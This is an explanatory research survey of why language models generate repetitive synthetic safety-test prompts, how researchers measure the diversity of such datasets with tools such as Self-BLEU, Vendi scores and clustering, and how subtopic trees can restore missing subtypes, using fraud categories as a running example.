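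The study doesn't prove that those 3,053 stories caused the repetition, which would require retraining the model without them. The 11 words also include ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor", so many of the matching stories may have nothing to do with lighthouses. The researchers suggest that post-training makes the blandest stories the safe choice by steering models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, but they leave this for others to test.

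### Calls have no memory of earlier ones

An uneven mix does more damage when nothing tracks earlier output. Lingo and Chhajer asked a model for five exam questions at a time and cleared the conversation after each of 200 calls. The first 30 batches were varied, but 34% of questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was 4%, so the problem depends heavily on the subject.

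The calls are independent, so the generator is as repetitive on call 1 as on call 200. But its most likely outputs accumulate in the dataset, so each new batch has more earlier outputs that it could duplicate.

A lack of memory isn't enough to explain the repetition, however. People who work separately have no memory of one another's ideas either. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each. They sorted the ideas by type of exercise, the need the product met and its form. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these, and the model's covered 89.

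Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to participants' starting points. A birdwatcher and a software engineer draw on different knowledge, while every session of a model draws on the same distribution. Participants' first ideas support this explanation. In random groups of ten participants, people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, and the model's covered 8.7. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol's covered 4.2, so this weakness hasn't disappeared as models have improved.

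Giving the generator a memory should reduce exact repeats, but it may not be enough to reach every subtype. The models in *HarmProfile* ran short of new topics even with a log of earlier ones.

### Example prompts narrow the output

A model predicts each token from all the text before it, including any examples in the instruction. Examples show the generator what format and tone to use, but if they all involve fake bank emails, it is likely to copy the topic too. A developer who puts the same examples in every call repeats this influence. Choosing them at random from a larger pool, as was done for AdvBench, adds only as much variety as the pool contains.

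The experiment with fitness products offers some indirect evidence. The model could see its earlier ideas within a session, and each new idea added about one new category on average, out of a possible three. People added new categories at the same rate. Deng and colleagues interpret this as fixation, in which early ideas limit later ones. For instance, a smart device that tracks progress may lead to other devices with sensors. The rate alone is weak evidence, since anyone adds fewer new ones as the list of 28 categories fills up.

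Their results with personas are more informative. In some sessions they told the model to answer as a particular person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The description stayed in the context for all ten ideas, and the ideas within a session became less varied, although sessions with different personas started from different points. This suggests that fixed text in an instruction can restrict everything written after it, though a persona isn't the same as an example prompt.

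Formatting may also contribute to the repetition. Chat models receive each request inside a template, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) reports that these markers significantly constrain the output on open-ended tasks.

### Why a higher temperature does little

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At each step the model gives every candidate for the next token a probability, and a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. A temperature of 2 takes square roots, which reverses squaring. If a generator picked its subtype in a single step from the five in the table above, a temperature of 2 would bring market manipulation back to 1 prompt in 20.

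But a generator picks tokens, and most tokens make no sense at any given point. Suppose one token has a 90% probability, ten sensible alternatives share 5%, and 10,000 senseless ones share the remaining 5%. Raising the temperature changes these invented shares as follows.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Ten sensible alternatives | 10,000 senseless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
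| 1.2 | 65% | 9% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 4% | 3% | 93% |

Raising the temperature slightly makes sensible alternatives a little more common and nonsense much more common. At a temperature of 2, sensible alternatives are rarer than they were at the starting temperature.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that across 14 models, a few valid tokens hold most of the probability, followed by a long tail that mixes valid and invalid ones. Developers can cut off the tail with a filter that keeps only the top-ranked tokens. But the valid tokens in the tail don't reliably rank above the invalid ones, so a cutoff strict enough to remove the invalid tokens also removes many valid ones. These losses multiply over the length of a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when this problem occurs at enough steps in generating the text, a model with any such filter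 that keeps the output valid can produce only an exponentially small share of the valid texts.

A moderate temperature probably matters most where several tokens are already close in probability, as with synonyms or alternative sentence openings, whereas the subtype may depend on a few early words for which one option dominates. Lingo and Chhajer also describe temperature as changing the words but not the underlying concepts, though they couldn't test this because their main model didn't offer the setting. Deng and colleagues tried a higher temperature, but it didn't close the gap with people. Yun and colleagues also found that the narrowing persisted at high temperatures.

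Temperature can do more when the whole answer is one word, because it then acts directly on the single choice that largely determines the concept. Even then, the effect depends on the model. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the word associations of people and models. People gave an average of 38.4 different first responses per cue word. At a temperature of 2, Mistral reached 33.8 and Llama 27.5, but Qwen only 2.6. The models' responses also became less typical of what people say as the temperature rose.

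*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested longer answers on a larger scale, asking 25 models each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times. At a temperature of 1.0, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. At a temperature of 2.0, with a filter called min-p to remove unlikely tokens, the share was still 61%.

### Why a second model may not help

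Jiang and colleagues found that different models also give similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Adding another generator may therefore not fill the gaps left by the first. DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, which come from different companies, were at the top of that range. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or text written by other models could be responsible, but they couldn't check because developers keep the details private. In one documented case, Olmo 3's Think version learned from the output of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and some of the examples for its Instruct version came from OpenAI's models. Different generators can therefore pick up the same patterns from a shared source.

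The similarity scores exaggerate the problem, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity. Jiang and colleagues had compared such pairs only with pairs of answers to unrelated questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas scored above 0.8. The original same-question pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

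They also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, while many other comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, were much rarer. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it makes the models look more alike than most topics would. Many of the rare comparisons came from five models that often gave several metaphors at once. Among answers with only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

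A fraud dataset with this distribution would have one dominant subtype and a few examples of others. A second generator with the same dominant subtype would mostly add more examples of it, plus a few rare subtypes.

Models differ in some of their habits. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared stories by 20 models and found that each overuses its own set of names. When they banned those names, the models began to overuse new ones. A second generator is therefore likely to add some subtypes, as the partial overlap that Ma and colleagues found also suggests, but fewer than a second independent writer would.

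## How is the narrowing measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

How narrow a dataset looks depends partly on the measurement method. The same prompts can vary in wording but repeat the same meanings, and changing one software setting can reverse the ranking of two generation methods. Researchers measure wording, meaning and topics separately, and some also plot how quickly new topics appear as a dataset grows.

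### Wording

The simplest measures count repeated word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and Distinct-n, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines it, is the share of n-grams that differ from one another:

Distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number. "Write a poem about rain" and "write a poem about snow" contain eight two-word sequences, five of them different, so they score about 0.63. If the second request becomes "compose some verse on drizzle", all eight are different and the score rises to 1, the maximum, although the two requests now ask for nearly the same poem. A generator that keeps rephrasing one fraud request can therefore score higher than one that puts many kinds of fraud into the same sentence template.

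Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others. It uses BLEU, a score of shared n-grams that translation researchers use to compare a translation with a reference text:

Self-BLEU = average of BLEU(text, all other texts)

A lower value means more varied wording. Ma and colleagues subtract this value from 1 for *HarmProfile*, so that higher means more varied, and average the result over sequences of three, four and five words.

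A third approach relies on the fact that repetitive files compress well. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) joins all the texts into one file and compresses it with the program gzip:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher compression ratio means more repetition. The ratio correlates strongly with most other wording measures and is much faster to compute than those that compare every pair of texts. A variant replaces each word with its part of speech before compressing, so sentences with the same grammar look alike even if they share no words. When the researchers compared news summaries written by people and by six models, this variant showed the most differences between the two groups. It suits datasets whose prompts are all polite sentences with the same structure.

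Length distorts most of these scores. In a sample of 500 news stories, the full articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the journalists' summaries averaged 52 words and had a ratio of 2.28. People wrote both, but the articles score as more repetitive because longer texts have more opportunities to reuse common phrases. Distinct-n has the same problem, and it also falls as a dataset gains prompts. Self-BLEU correlates only weakly with length.

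One crude fix is to cut every text to the length of the shortest source. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* does this for its compression and n-gram scores, and describes it as a partial solution. It discards text, and adding a shorter source later means recalculating every score. *Beyond Surface Alignment* instead gives an adjusted Distinct-n, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number one would expect from random draws:

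adjusted Distinct-n = different n-grams / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^N))

N is the total number of n-grams, and V is the number of possible n-grams, which is the vocabulary size raised to the power n. The adjustment can be large for single words but has almost no effect on longer sequences, because V is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and N = 100,000 two-word sequences, the denominator is about 99,998, so the adjusted score is almost the same as the ordinary one.

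### Meaning

With embeddings, the usual distance between two prompts is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and the most common measure averages it over every pair:

mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − cos(a, b)) over all pairs

This average can be higher for the narrower dataset. Suppose one dataset has two equally common subtypes a distance of 1 apart, and another has ten equally common subtypes, each 0.5 from the others. If all prompts within a subtype are identical, the first dataset scores about 0.50 and the second about 0.45, because the first dataset's subtypes are farther apart.

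Another option is to average each prompt's distance to its closest neighbour:

nearest-neighbour distance = average of (1 − cos(a, closest other prompt to a))

Nearest-neighbour distance detects crowding better, but a dataset with 500 different requests that each appear twice scores 0, the same as 1,000 copies of one request. Ma and colleagues average over each item's 16 nearest neighbours, so a single duplicate has little effect. The score also falls as a generator adds more prompts, because neighbours get closer even if the range of topics stays the same.

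The near-duplicate rate, or the share of prompts that are near-duplicates of another, is easier to interpret. Lingo and Chhajer use a version that compares the end of a run of 200 batches with its beginning:

collapse rate = ideas in the last 50 batches with a similarity above 0.85 to any idea in the first 50 / all ideas in the last 50

The near-duplicate rate doesn't count repeats of ideas from the middle 100 batches or repeats within the last 50. It also can't fairly test a method that uses the same embeddings and threshold to reject similar ideas, because the result has to be 0%. Lingo and Chhajer's method, Dynamic Context Evolution, includes such a filter and also steers each new batch away from earlier output. They therefore recalculated the rate for their packaging ideas with a second embedding model. Their method stayed at 0%, which is better evidence than the original result. But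 the rate for plain prompting fell from 4.0% to 0.8% with the same ideas and threshold, so a near-duplicate rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the embedding model.

### The effective number of subtypes

Suppose a developer has a list of ten fraud subtypes and labels 1,000 prompts with them. The counts are 520, 210, 110, 60, 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4, with phishing the largest. Coverage is perfect:

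coverage = subtypes present / subtypes on the list = 10 / 10

More than half the prompts are about phishing, and the four rarest subtypes have 35 prompts between them. Coverage becomes a stricter measure if a subtype counts as covered only when it has a minimum number of prompts. Nine subtypes have at least 5 prompts, eight have at least 10, and six have at least 20.

The effective number of subtypes takes the whole distribution into account. It is the number of equally common subtypes that would be as diverse as the uneven mix. If p is a subtype's share of the prompts, the version that uses entropy is:

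effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The fraud prompts have an entropy of 1.46, so their effective number of subtypes is exp(1.46), or about 4.3. According to *The Vendi Score* (2022), ecologists commonly define species diversity this way. Another version is the inverse Simpson index, 1 / Σ p², where Σ p² is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts share a subtype. For the fraud prompts, that chance is 0.33, which gives an effective number of 3.0.

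Both versions belong to a family called Hill numbers, (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)), in which a higher q gives more weight to common subtypes. (For q = 1 and q = ∞, the value is the limit of the formula.)

| q | Equivalent to | Fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of subtypes present | 10 |
| 1 | Exponential of entropy | 4.3 |
| 2 | Inverse Simpson index | 3.0 |
| ∞ | 1 / largest share | 1.9 |

None of these measures is the correct one. The entropy version is more sensitive to rare subtypes, while the inverse Simpson index mostly reflects how much phishing dominates. A developer also needs the count for each subtype, because an effective number of 4.3 doesn't show which subtypes need more prompts.

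The result depends heavily on the list of subtypes. If the developer split phishing into five kinds with 104 prompts each, the entropy version would rise from 4.3 to 10.0 without any change to the prompts. Effective numbers are therefore comparable only between datasets that use the same list. Labelling errors can also make a subtype seem present when it isn't. If 1% of the labels are wrong, ten prompts are mislabelled, which is as many as the two rarest subtypes have together.

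The Vendi score applies the same idea to embeddings and needs no labels. To calculate it, put the similarity of every pair of prompts in a square table and divide each entry by the number of prompts. The table's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, add up to 1 and take the place of the subtype shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all prompts are identical, to the number of prompts, when all are unrelated. According to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025), a score of v means the collection is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples. For the three fraud prompts with made-up embeddings from the first section, two about phishing and one about a forged diploma, the eigenvalues are about 0.79, 0.21 and 0, so the score is 1.7.

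*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers and proves how the eigenvalues relate to the shares. The Vendi scores for the 1,000 fraud prompts would match the effective numbers exactly if prompts had a similarity of 1 within a subtype and 0 across subtypes. But real fraud prompts all resemble one another to some extent. For q = 2, the Vendi score is 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs, so it would fall from 3.0 to 2.0 if different subtypes had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0. More variety within phishing would raise it again. A Vendi score of 2.0 can therefore reflect very different mixes of subtypes.

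### Topics from clustering

Without labels or a list, a developer can try to find the topics by clustering. K-means starts with a number of clusters, k, that the developer chooses. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A measure called inertia adds up how far the prompts lie from their centres:

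inertia = Σ (distance from each prompt to its cluster's centre)²

A higher inertia indicates more spread. The number of clusters doesn't measure variety, since the developer chose it. Rare subtypes tend to disappear into larger groups, because four prompts add little to the inertia even if they lie far from a centre. The centres' starting positions are random, so two runs can group the same prompts differently.

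HDBSCAN groups embeddings in dense regions and leaves isolated ones without a cluster. The developer sets a minimum cluster size instead of choosing the number of clusters in advance, and this setting can remove the subtypes that matter most. If the minimum is five, the fraud subtype with four prompts can't form its own cluster, and if it is ten, the subtype with six can't either.

BERTopic, the method behind the topic counts in *HarmProfile*, also describes each cluster by its characteristic words. The topic score there is:

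topic coverage = topics with at least one item from the model / all topics found

Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 merge the detailed topics into themes with readable names. This makes the results easier to check, but the names depend on a model's judgement.

Clusters can differ greatly from the categories in a safety policy. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues, 2023) clustered harmful questions and compared the clusters with seven harm labels, using the adjusted Rand index, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match. Ordinary HDBSCAN scored 0.18 on the five clusters examined. The paper's own method starts with every question in a separate cluster and merges similar ones, and also considers how harmful the models' answers were. It scored between 0.16 and 0.33, depending on the model that answered. Many of the questions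 fitted more than one label, which may partly explain the weak match.

These were broad harm categories, and subtypes of fraud are probably harder to separate.

### Growth curves

A growth curve plots the number of topics found so far against the number of prompts written. If each prompt is independent and the shares stay fixed, the expected number of subtypes after n prompts is:

expected subtypes = Σ (1 − (1 − p)^n)

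For a generator with the shares in the fraud example, this gives 3.9 subtypes after 10 prompts, 8.1 after 100 and almost exactly 10 after 1,000. The curve flattens because the common subtypes appear first, even though the generator's behaviour never changes.

A flat curve doesn't prove that the generator has no more topics. If it wrote about another topic once in every 100,000 prompts, a run of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including it. In *HarmProfile*, for example, the model could still write about other hate topics when the researchers named them, even after its curve had flattened. A curve that is still rising shows that more prompts would add topics, though not which ones.

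Lingo and Chhajer plot a slightly different measure, the average distance from each new idea to the closest earlier one. Under plain prompting it fell from 1.0 to about 0.20 within 60 batches. Part of this fall is inevitable, even for a very inventive generator, because the closest of the roughly 300 ideas accumulated by then is likely to be nearer than the closest of five. The useful evidence is the comparison with their steered method, whose curve stayed higher.

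### Do the measures rank datasets correctly?

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on datasets whose order from least to most diverse was known in advance. Each dataset had 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. In one series the number of topics rose from 10 to 50, in another the sentences became more evenly spread over 50 topics, and in a third the 50 topics came from an increasingly wide range of fields. A good measure should rank the five datasets in each series correctly.

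No measure responded to only one of these changes, so a developer can't tell from a higher score whether a dataset has more topics, a better balance or topics that are further apart. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three changes, and Su and colleagues recommend against using it. Graph Entropy, which they calculate from a network built over the embeddings, did best overall. Its average correlation with the correct order was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. To compare the number of topics, they recommend nearest-neighbour distance or the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts.

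These results may be too optimistic for safety prompts. Wikipedia topics such as prisons and the history of mathematics are much further apart than invoice fraud and phishing. The test also checked only the order of the datasets, not whether a difference in scores was large enough to matter. On the other hand, about 18% of the sentences in a sample weren't really about their assigned topic, which may have made the measures look worse than they are.

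In a test closer to the problem of safety prompts, Ding and colleagues compared sets with many harmful topics in a single template against sets with a single harmful topic in many templates. A measure of topic variety should score the many-topic sets higher, but the usual measures mostly scored the single-topic sets higher.

| Measure | Many topics, one template | One topic, many templates |
|---|---|---|
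| Wording (from Self-BLEU) | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03–0.09 |
| Meaning (general embeddings) | 0.21–0.27 | 0.26–0.50 |
| Meaning (LLaMA-Guard embeddings) | 0.11–0.15 | 0.03–0.05 |

The general embeddings evidently reflected the template as well as the topic. Embeddings from the guard model LLaMA-Guard-3-1B put the sets in the right order, probably because a guard model learns to distinguish kinds of harm. But the ranges overlapped for the two other guard models Ding and colleagues tried. Each single-topic set covered a whole category, such as malware or economic harm. An embedding that separates these categories might still place all kinds of fraud close together.

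Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared automatic diversity scores with GPT-4o's judgements of which of two sets of four sentences was more varied. On a sample of 70 pairs, GPT-4o's choices matched those of human annotators 80.6% of the time. Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o in 48% to 53% of cases, about the rate expected by chance, while the embedding measures agreed in 72% to 81%.

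Most of Self-BLEU's failures came from sentences that the researchers had deliberately made nonsensical or scrambled. Among sensible sentences, the version that counts three-word sequences agreed with GPT-4o in 67% to 74% of cases, so Self-BLEU is less misleading for a generator that writes fluent prompts. However, the tests used sets of four sentences, and the results may not hold for a dataset of thousands.

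Ma and colleagues scored the same test cases for diversity of wording, meaning and topic. The scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.51, so each statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in another. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the three scores measure different aspects of diversity. Some of the disagreement could also be measurement error. The researchers acknowledge that other embedding or clustering choices could change the rankings of models.

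### How much depends on the settings?

What a developer measures depends partly on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people and by language models on the same topics. The Vendi scores were similar with embeddings of meaning (89.0 for people and 83.8 for models) but further apart with embeddings of style (3.3 and 1.57). The models had covered similar content in a much more uniform style, which neither embedding would have shown alone.

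Even two models that both embed meaning can disagree. Lingo and Chhajer score each batch of ideas by combining how unobvious the generator rates an idea with how far it lies from earlier ones:

batch score = average of (1 − estimated probability) × (distance to the closest earlier idea)

They then divide the last batch's score by the first batch's to measure how much novelty remains. With their original embeddings, the steered method retained 28.5% and plain prompting 27.0%. With a second embedding model, plain prompting retained 32.7% and the steered method 28.7%, so the top two of the four methods in this check swapped places although the ideas were the same. The original gap was small, and across three runs the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.50), so this measure doesn't show that either method is better. Dividing by the first batch's score also favours a method that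 starts with low novelty, because it has less novelty to lose.

The number of clusters also depends on the settings. Lingo and Chhajer counted HDBSCAN clusters in the ideas from both methods at four minimum cluster sizes, averaging over three runs.

| Minimum cluster size | Plain prompting | Steered method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.7 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 17.7 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

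The steered method produces more clusters than plain prompting at three of the four minimum cluster sizes, but plain prompting produces far more at the smallest size, 3. Lingo and Chhajer suggest this is likely because the smallest setting breaks repetitive output into many small groups. Three versions of the same idea are enough to form a cluster, so repetition can raise the count. The steered method's filter removes many such groups before the count.

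Individual runs varied too. With a minimum cluster size of 5, plain prompting produced 2, 14 and 17 clusters in the three runs, and the steered method produced 18, 18 and 17. The two methods tied in one run, and most of the difference in their averages comes from the run in which plain prompting produced only 2 clusters. The count can fall as a dataset grows, because new ideas can fill the gap between two clusters and merge them. In one run of plain prompting, the count went from 2 after 50 batches to 8 after 100, then back to 2 after 200.

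The steered method produced a more consistent number of clusters and led at most settings. But a study that reported only one run at one setting could have found a large advantage for either method.

### Off-category prompts and missing subtypes

Diversity scores rise when a generator writes off-topic prompts. Suppose 100 of the 520 phishing prompts in the fraud example were instead harmless questions about 100 unrelated subjects. If a measure counted each question as a separate kind, the effective number by entropy would rise from 4.3 to 8.8, even though the dataset would cover no new kinds of fraud and have 100 fewer usable prompts.

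Zhang, Peng and Bollegala found a similar effect in their nonsensical sentences. On their scale, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 20.1 for ordinary sets from GPT-4-turbo and 35.2 for nonsensical ones. The embedding measures were better than Self-BLEU at identifying the more varied of two poor sets, but they still tended to score poor sets above good ones. The researchers conclude that nobody should measure diversity without checking quality. For safety prompts, the quality check has to come before the diversity score and include whether each prompt belongs to its harm category. Otherwise, a method that makes the generator drift out of the category may appear to fix the collapse.

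A subtype missing from both the prompts and the developer's list is harder to detect. Coverage can still be 100%, and clusters and embedding distances cannot reveal the gap because they are computed only from the prompts in the dataset.

To find such a gap, the developer needs information from outside the dataset and the list, such as recent fraud reports, real user requests or a specialist's knowledge. The new source will still reveal only the subtypes it contains.

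### Which measures answer which question?

Since no score covers wording, meaning and topics together, the choice should depend on what the developer wants to know.

| Question | Measures to combine | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Do the prompts share phrases or sentence patterns? | Self-BLEU and compression ratio, for both words and parts of speech | Compare equal numbers of prompts of similar length |
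| Are many prompts the same request in different words? | Near-duplicate rate at several thresholds, plus a reading of pairs close to each threshold | Use a different embedding model from the filter's |
| Does the dataset include the known subtypes in reasonable proportions? | Coverage with a minimum count, effective number and the counts themselves | Keep the list fixed and check the labels of rare subtypes |
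| Does it contain topics that the list omits? | Clustering at several settings, plus a reading of each cluster and of the prompts left out | Don't treat the number of clusters as a number of subtypes |
| Would more prompts from the same generator help? | Growth curves for both listed subtypes and clusters | A flat curve may hide rare subtypes |
| Which of two datasets is more varied overall? | Graph Entropy or the Vendi score, with at least two embedding models | Remove off-category prompts first and compare equal numbers |

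Labels from a fixed list provide the most direct evidence of within-category mode collapse, because they are the only measure here that identifies the subtypes by name. Labeling takes more work than computing an embedding score, but a developer can label just a random sample. In the fraud example, a sample of 500 would give a good estimate of the share of phishing. But if the full dataset were large, the sample would have about a 13% chance of missing the rarest subtype entirely, so checking for rare subtypes takes a larger sample or a targeted search.

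## Does splitting a category into finer subtopics restore the missing subtypes?

In subtopic expansion, a developer has a language model split a harm category into subtopics, and those into finer ones, before generating prompts. The generator then receives a specific subtype, such as "invoice fraud", instead of the basic pipeline's "fraud". This restores a missing subtype if it is on the list, because a capable generator can usually write about a topic it is given. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, did so for all 100 of the hate topics it had missed. Expansion does nothing for subtypes the list omits. Safety developers have built lists with thousands of entries, but the projects described below don't measure how much the finer topics add.

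### Why a list helps

Across independent calls, a model keeps producing the same common subtypes, but when it writes a list, it usually names each item once. Every item can then get the same number of prompts, however rarely the model would produce it otherwise. In a run of 5,000 prompts, a subtype that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the model's direct output would get about five prompts, but it would get 250 if it were one of 20 items on a list.

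The subtype still has to appear in the list of subtopics at least once, though, and the model that writes the list may well be the one that generates the prompts, with the same biases. Asking for the list several times improves the odds. If a rare subtype has a 10% chance of appearing in one list, it has about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent lists, and about 88% in 20. A subtype that the model has not learned about will stay missing however often the developer asks.

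### The procedure

Most versions follow these steps:

1. Describe the category, including what falls outside it.
2. Ask a model to propose subtopics.
3. Show the list to the same model or another one, and ask what is missing.
4. Merge subtopics that overlap and remove any that don't belong.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each subtopic, down to a set depth.
6. Write a fixed number of prompts for each leaf, the finest subtopic in the tree.

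With b subtopics per split and d levels of splitting, the tree has b^d leaves. Five subtopics per split give 125 leaves after three levels, and ten per split give 10,000 after four.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TREESYNTH*, developed a version for mathematics, code and psychology data. It borrows the structure of a decision tree, which sorts every example into exactly one leaf. At each node, a model writes ten examples, called pivot samples, that are as different from one another as possible. In a second call, a model picks the criterion that best separates them and groups them by it. For mathematics problems, the criterion might be the kind of number used, with integers in some problems and fractions in others. Ten examples are unlikely to show every value, so a third call adds the missing ones, here decimals and percentages. Each value becomes a new node. The tree grows one level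 at a time, to a depth of four (three for psychology). A model then writes ten items per leaf from a description that combines all the values on the path from the top.

The single criterion is meant to prevent subtopics from overlapping. A model asked simply for kinds of fraud might list phishing, cryptocurrency fraud and fraud against the elderly, and one scheme could be all three. If the model divides fraud only by type of victim, that scheme belongs only under fraud against the elderly.

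When a criterion has more than ten values, the method keeps them in one node and draws from them at random. This stops the tree from filling up with trivial nodes, such as one for every number that could appear in a problem. Random sampling would be a poor choice for a long list of fraud subtypes, since it can miss some of them.

Wang and colleagues describe their leaves as covering the whole space without overlap. But this depends on the model following instructions to make the values complete and distinct, and the experiments don't check whether it did.

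Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, put more work into finding missing subtopics. Their system, Simula, gives the model a topic along with the topics above and beside it, has it propose subtopics several times, and pools the proposals. In a separate call, the model critiques the pooled list and adds, removes, merges or edits entries. After finishing a level, the model can also write a plan for the next one, so that separate calls split their topics about equally finely.

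Simula builds several trees for a dataset, one for each way the data should vary. For fraud prompts, the trees might cover the type of fraud, the format of the request and the user's apparent expertise. The system draws an entry from each tree and has the model write an example that fits the combination. Simula's users can restrict which trees it combines, to avoid absurd mixtures, and can give some groups of combinations more weight.

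### A fraud tree with 20 leaves

Suppose the pivot samples for fraud describe scams against individuals, businesses and investors. The criterion is then who is deceived, and the completion step adds insurers, public bodies, and schools and employers. Another round of splitting might produce this hypothetical tree.

| Who is deceived | Leaves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Bank phishing, romance scams, rental scams, fake charity appeals | 4 |
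| Businesses | Invoice fraud, payroll fraud, refund fraud, procurement fraud | 4 |
| Investors | Ponzi schemes, market manipulation, fake token sales | 3 |
| Insurers | False injury claims, inflated property claims, faked deaths | 3 |
| Public bodies | Tax fraud, benefit fraud, grant fraud | 3 |
| Schools and employers | Forged diplomas, exam cheating, fake references | 3 |

The model also proposed "supplier impersonation" under businesses, but this overlapped with invoice fraud, so the critic merged the two.

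At 50 prompts per leaf, the tree yields 1,000 prompts, as many as in the collapsed fraud set described at the start. Fifty of them are about market manipulation, which was absent from that set. If the developer split every leaf into five and kept the same total, there would be 100 leaves with ten prompts each. Another such split would leave 500 leaves with two each.

Subtopics with few prompts are a particular problem in a test set. If a guard model catches all ten prompts about grant fraud, its true miss rate on such prompts could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 50 prompts and no misses, the limit falls to about 6%. Both figures assume that the prompts are independent, and ten near-copies would be even weaker evidence.

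Omissions near the top of the tree remove the most leaves. If the completion step had overlooked insurers, the tree would have lost three leaves. Small omissions also accumulate, which Davidson and colleagues call progressive coverage loss. A model that finds 90% of the subtopics at each split will have 81% of the leaves after two levels and 73% after three.

Equal quotas create a different problem, because a topic's share of the dataset depends on how finely the model split it. Bank phishing is one of 20 leaves here, so it gets 5% of the prompts. If the model can generate many phishing subtopics and splits it into ten leaves, phishing gets 10 of 29 leaves, or 34% of the prompts, which brings back much of the original collapse. Simula's level-by-level plan should reduce differences in how finely topics are split. A developer can also divide the prompts equally among the branches at every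 split, so that extra leaves under phishing divide phishing's share instead of adding to it.

Equal quotas also don't match how often each fraud occurs. Suppose a guard model misses 2% of phishing prompts and 30% of grant-fraud prompts. A test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 16%. If 95% of real requests are about phishing and 5% are about grant fraud, the real miss rate is 3.4%. The equal test is still worth running because it exposes the weakness on grant fraud, and the developer can reweight the results afterwards. The weights could come from fraud reports or a service's own logs, although both reflect only the cases somebody noticed.

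### How many topics do model-written lists miss?

Davidson and colleagues tested Simula's trees against six taxonomies written by experts. They measured a tree's completeness as the share of valid expert topics that a model judged to have an equivalent in the tree. For comparison, they also had a model expand each subject directly, without Simula's repeated proposals and criticism. The table shows four of the six subjects.

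| Expert taxonomy | Direct expansion | Simula |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful online content | 59% | 75% |
| Risks of language models | 47% | 87% |
| Chemical elements | 78% | 99% |
| Classes of animals | 35% | 46% |

Simula's tree was more complete on all six subjects, so asking repeatedly and then criticising the answers is worth the extra calls, at least for completeness. But it still missed a quarter of the experts' topics on harmful content, the subject closest to a safety policy.

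In the scientific subjects, the model found nearly all the chemical elements, which are few and well known, but fewer than half of the animal classes, many of which are obscure. This suggests that obscure topics may be the ones that go missing. If fraud follows the same pattern, a list of its subtopics will include phishing every time but tend to lack the unusual schemes that the developer built the tree to find.

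The generated trees also had many relevant topics that the experts had left out. For every 100 valid topics on the expert list of harmful content, Simula's tree had about 75 of the same topics and 86 new ones, so a combined list would have about 186. This is a good argument for human review, provided that reviewers add topics of their own, because only approving or deleting the model's suggestions would not restore the missing 25.

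These percentages are uncertain. Models from the same family wrote the trees and judged them, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, and the judge could have accepted a vague topic as a match for a specific one. The experts' list of harmful content also dates from 2020 and is public, so the model may have learned from it during training, which wouldn't help it with a fraud that appeared last month. On the other hand, a current model would probably miss less than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off and without tailoring the instructions to each subject.

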